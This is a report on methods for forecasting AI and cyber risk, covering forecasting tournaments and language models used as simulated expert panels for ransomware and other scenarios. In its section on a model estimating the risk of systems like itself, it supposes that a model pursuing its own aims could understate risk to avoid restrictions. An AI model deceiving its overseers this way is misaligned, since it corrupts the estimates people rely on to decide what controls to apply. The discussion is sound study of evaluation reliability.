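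Precursors, the events that must happen before the harm, can show where a disagreement comes from. Petra's 0.1% might come from 10 destructive commands a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past every safeguard and backup. Quentin's 10% might come from 100 commands and a 1 in 1,000 chance. The company could tell from its logs within a few weeks whether 10 or 100 is closer. To favour the true failure rate over the other by 20 to 1, it would need about 2,100 drills if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and about 4,500 if it is 1 in 10,000. An automated test could run that many, but the drills would have to resemble real failures.

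Near-term questions can do the same for risks that have no incident record. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests forecasting indicators such as the share of synthetic DNA companies that screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their views the most.

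To raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Hardly any single result before 2030 could be that informative. Several results combined could be, but only if they are largely independent and both sides agree beforehand on what each would show.

### What the 2022 tournament can show

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly tests whether accuracy on short-term questions helps identify who is right about long-term ones. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and disease. They wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other, but their long-term estimates remained far apart. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median for human extinction from disease by 2100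 was 0.012%, while the median of seven experts on biological risk was 1.01%, about 84 times as high.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Their short-term accuracy is therefore no general reason to prefer one group's forecasts for the next 75 years.

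On AI progress, though, there was a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI models actually achieved on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
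| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If we treat each result as an event that happened, the average Brier score is 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters. Someone who had said 50% each time would have scored 0.25 and beaten both. Multiplying the three ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives 17 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the three results aren't independent.

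*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. The results fell far into the upper tail of their distributions, so the superforecasters were overprecise about AI despite their good record on other topics.

These results are a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence on whether better AI leads to disaster, which also depends on who would misuse it, how well safeguards work and how governments respond. A group that is better at predicting test scores can still be worse at predicting what people will manage to do with the models. In the laboratory trial with novices, for example, the superforecasters predicted the success rates better than the virologists did.

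In the forecasts about disease, Williams found that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for specific dangers, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons, although they disagreed widely about extinction. The outcomes of questions on which both groups agree can't show which group is right. The experts may have had a danger in mind that no question covered, or one group may not have reconciled its estimate of the total risk with its estimates for specific dangers. Asking both groups to explain the gap would probably reveal more than waiting for those questions to resolve.

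## Language models as substitute experts

Detailed risk models take a lot of experts' time. SaferAI's ransomware scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert. At that rate, nine scenarios with five experts each would require 2,250 estimates. Murray and colleagues say a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives an older example, a safety study of five American nuclear plants that occupied several hundred experts over several years.

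Language models can answer the same questions in minutes. When Lorenz and Fritz had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 repeat the ransomware study in the role of five experts, the run took 11 minutes and cost about $11. An analyst can therefore repeat the exercise whenever the evidence changes. The main question is whether the answers are good enough to use, especially for quantities that nobody can check.

### SaferAI's simulated panel

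SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its estimator and gave it five personas, each describing an imaginary cybersecurity expert with a different career and way of thinking. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, generated profiles of this kind. One example in SaferAI's methodology is a "red team operator", who attacks companies' systems to test them and cares most about what works in practice.

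For each factor in a scenario, the prompt supplied a persona and the baseline without AI, including its interval. The estimator first broke the benchmark task into steps and judged how hard they were. It then considered what else an AI model could do if it could solve the task, and gave a first estimate of the factor. After examining what its interval implied, it gave its final numbers. There was only one round, because Murray and colleagues had found that a second one made little difference to the quality of the estimates. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

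Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI had tested this approach in four ways, which Murray and colleagues summarise. The estimator could distinguish hard Cybench tasks from easy ones by their descriptions, and its estimates of how much an AI model would help criminals were higher for models that solved harder tasks. Its estimates moved in the right direction when the researchers made the attackers more capable or the defenders better prepared. The estimates were also close to those of one of the two human groups in SaferAI's pilot.

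In another check, the estimator produced one set of estimates from AI models' Cybench results and another from the same models' BountyBench results. The two sets differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Most of these tests measure consistency, so an estimator that always doubled the true effect of AI could pass them.

### Comparison with nine human experts

Human experts and the simulated panel both estimated the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

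The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both panels started from the same baseline and a probability of 70% can't rise by more than 43% before it reaches 100%. An estimator that repeated the baseline might also have come close for some factors. Errors in the quantities, by contrast, multiply. If the simulated panel's estimates of the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each half the human figures, its estimate of total damage would be an eighth of the human panel's. The two panels' estimates of how much AI raises total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

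The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been too similar. The human panel became less certain as the AI model in the question became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such models in use. The simulated panel's uncertainty showed no clear pattern and was lowest for the AI available at the time.

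In some cases the simulated panel gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model. The question says that the more capable model can solve the harder task and all the easier ones, so its risk should be at least as high. The panel may have responded to how closely each task resembled the attack, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks wrongly. The human experts gave steadily rising estimates, but they saw all the tasks together and may have felt that their numbers ought to rise.

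### How a narrower interval lowers the mean

The simulated panel's estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage in two of the nine scenarios: espionage by a highly capable state and ransomware against large companies. One reason was an argument in the estimator's rationales that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The other was that the estimator often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline interval with a narrow, symmetric one, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

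Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely €1 million but could be anything from €0.2 million to €10 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of

(0.2 + 4 × 1 + 10)/6 = €2.4 million

The estimator now judges that AI raises the most likely damage to €1.2 million, and gives limits of €0.6 million and €1.8 million. The new mean is

(0.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 1.8)/6 = €1.2 million

The estimator said that AI makes attacks 20% more damaging, but the risk model now shows the damage falling by half. The calculation no longer includes the €10 million attacks, although the estimator gave no reason to exclude them.

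An analyst can avoid this by asking for a multiplier and applying it to the whole baseline curve. With a multiplier of 1.2, the mean rises from €2.4 million to €2.8 million. The analyst should then widen the curve to allow for uncertainty about the multiplier.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions whose answers they knew. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked five personas to estimate it from the remaining results and a description of the agent. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other agents.

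Memorized scores don't explain this accuracy. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. For the third, Cybench, the researchers asked the models to recall the scores without seeing any other results, and the models' errors were about three to four times as large.

The researchers also varied how much information the panel received. The correlations were −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym when the names of agents and benchmarks were hidden, and 0.97 and 0.92 with full information. The correlations were negative because an estimator with nothing else to go on will guess near the average of the agents it can see, and hiding a strong agent lowers that average. Nearly all the improvement came from the agents' names, which let the estimator reason that one model is stronger than a second and weaker than a third.

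Such a ranking helps with benchmark scores, but no similar ranking exists for the number of ransomware gangs in a world with better AI. Even in these tests, the largest errors on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and estimates of future risk require this kind of extrapolation. The tests used a single round, so they don't show that discussion between personas improves accuracy.

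### Two models, two very different gangs

Lorenz and Fritz used the full Delphi procedure for comparisons with human experts, and a language model also acted as facilitator, summarising the answers between rounds.

In SaferAI's pilot, the two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of Group A, the group with the higher estimates, and Opus 4.1 was about 13 points above it. SaferAI's own estimator had agreed with the more cautious human experts. When human groups differ this much, a simulated panel can easily agree with one of them, so that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

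In the ransomware study, both models stayed close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. These are the final medians for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks, and the last row multiplies the two above it:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
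| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels' estimates of the number of attacks differ by a factor of 19, although their written reasons include the same limits, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market. SaferAI's estimator gave lower quantities than the human experts, while Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, even though both are Anthropic models. An analyst therefore can't assume that language models generally estimate too low or too high and correct for it.

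Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the experts' figure. When they added measurements from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, so new evidence does change the answers, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the change was the right size. To judge that, an analyst would have to ask how probable the measurements are if the ice melts quickly and if it melts slowly, as the facilitator asked Jonas about his six incidents.

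### A ransom of $550,000 or $165,000

One disagreement came from the wording of a question. The ransomware study's briefing gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as the average payment among them. The question was then what the mean ransom is across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which is a reasonable reading of the question.

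The discussion round made the problem worse for Opus 4.1. The one persona that had used the intended figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, citing only that the estimate was an outlier. None of the Opus personas' written reasons mentioned the 30%, so the researchers found the cause only by reading the longer reasoning that the model had produced before answering. After they reworded the question, every persona's initial estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

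Human participants might have asked about the ambiguity, as those in SaferAI's pilot did with other questions, and the facilitator might then have caught it. In the simulated panels, it came up only in the models' reasoning, which nobody had to read. But Lorenz and Fritz could correct the question and rerun it the same day, which is hardly possible with nine busy people.

### Five personas are not five experts

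Averaging helps because different people make different mistakes. Personas played by the same language model share its training, so their mistakes tend to be the same. If every pair of n estimates has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates of the same quality. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth 1.2 independent experts, and a hundred personas are worth 1.25.

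Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of persona. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. Discussion reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points but the gap between models only to 4.4. The personas' final agreement is therefore a poor measure of certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend checking the spread before discussion and the differences between models. Using models from several companies should help, although they learn from much of the same text and may still share errors.

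### Estimating the risk of a system like itself

SaferAI's study is also partly circular. The researchers defined the current state of AI on Cybench by the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve, and then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much a model with those capabilities would help criminals. Language models also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and a human expert checked part of the ranking.

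A language model's estimates of AI risk could be distorted in several ways. If the model doesn't know about a method of attack, it will leave that method out, even if criminals could use it with help from the system under assessment. Training may have made the model too modest or too confident about what systems like it can do, and the company that trains it has an interest in the result. In the worst case, a model that pursued its own aims could give low estimates to avoid restrictions, and nobody could compare those estimates with the true values. The published comparisons show no consistent bias in favour of AI, since one Anthropic model gave lower quantities than the human experts and another gave higher ones, but they weren't designed to detect such a bias. An analyst can at least choose an estimator from a different developer than the system under assessment.

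### Human panels can't be checked either

Nobody knows whether the right answer is 27, 30 or 175 actors, so the human median can't be treated as correct. Lorenz and Fritz consider this problem inherent in expert elicitation and respond by looking for failures. A reliable estimator must be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates must respond to relevant evidence. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

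This is a good reply to anyone who holds language models to a standard of proof that human panels have never met, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. A police analyst may have spent years counting gangs, while a language model works from what people have written about them. Human experts with different careers are also more likely to disagree when the evidence is poor, so users of their estimates can see that it is weak. That signal can be missing with five personas simulated by a language model, because they can all make the same error.

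Forecasting records offer a partial check on language models' estimates. Lorenz and Fritz cite research from 2024 in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds on questions about future events. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, compares language models with human forecasters on such questions, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't yet focus on AI risk. Skill at forecasting elections or prices is weak evidence of skill at estimating how many people will turn to crime because AI makes it easier.

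A simulated panel's answer is safer to use as a prior that data can soon outweigh. *AutoElicit* (2024) uses language models to supply priors for statistical models. Suppose a simulated panel's distribution for an incident rate is Gamma(8, 4), with a mean of 2 a year. An analyst who doubts its precision can replace it with Gamma(2, 1), which has the same mean and a quarter of the weight. If 6 incidents occur in the first year, the estimate rises to 4 a year, compared with 2.8 under the original distribution.

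### Checks before using the estimates

The analyst should first test whether the estimated risk rises with the AI model's capability. Each capability level should be asked about in a fresh conversation, because an estimator that can see its earlier answers may make each number larger than the last. Repeating every question several times shows which reversals, where a more capable model gets a lower risk estimate, are random variation. If a reversal remains, the analyst should check whether the tasks are in the wrong order instead of sorting the answers, which would hide the problem.

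The analyst can check the estimator's intervals by asking it about an AI model that gives criminals no help. The estimator should return the baseline it received, including the interval. If it received €0.2 million to €10 million and returns €0.5 million to €1.5 million, its other intervals are probably also too narrow, and the means calculated from them are probably too low.

In the ransom example, the analyst can test the wording by asking separately for the average payment among victims who pay and the average over all successful attacks, with non-payers counted as zero. If 30% of victims pay, the second answer should be 30% of the first. Any other ratio means the estimator has misinterpreted a question or given inconsistent answers.

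Finally, the analyst should test the estimator on questions that resemble those in the risk model but have known answers. These should include counts and amounts of money, where the panels disagreed most, and the answers should have become public only after the estimator's training data ended. The analyst should also check how often the estimator's stated ranges contain the true answer, which they did between 39% and 80% of the time in Lorenz and Fritz's tests, depending on the benchmark. If the estimator's counts are often wrong by a factor of 3, its intervals in the risk model should extend at least that far in both directions, however confident its answers sound.
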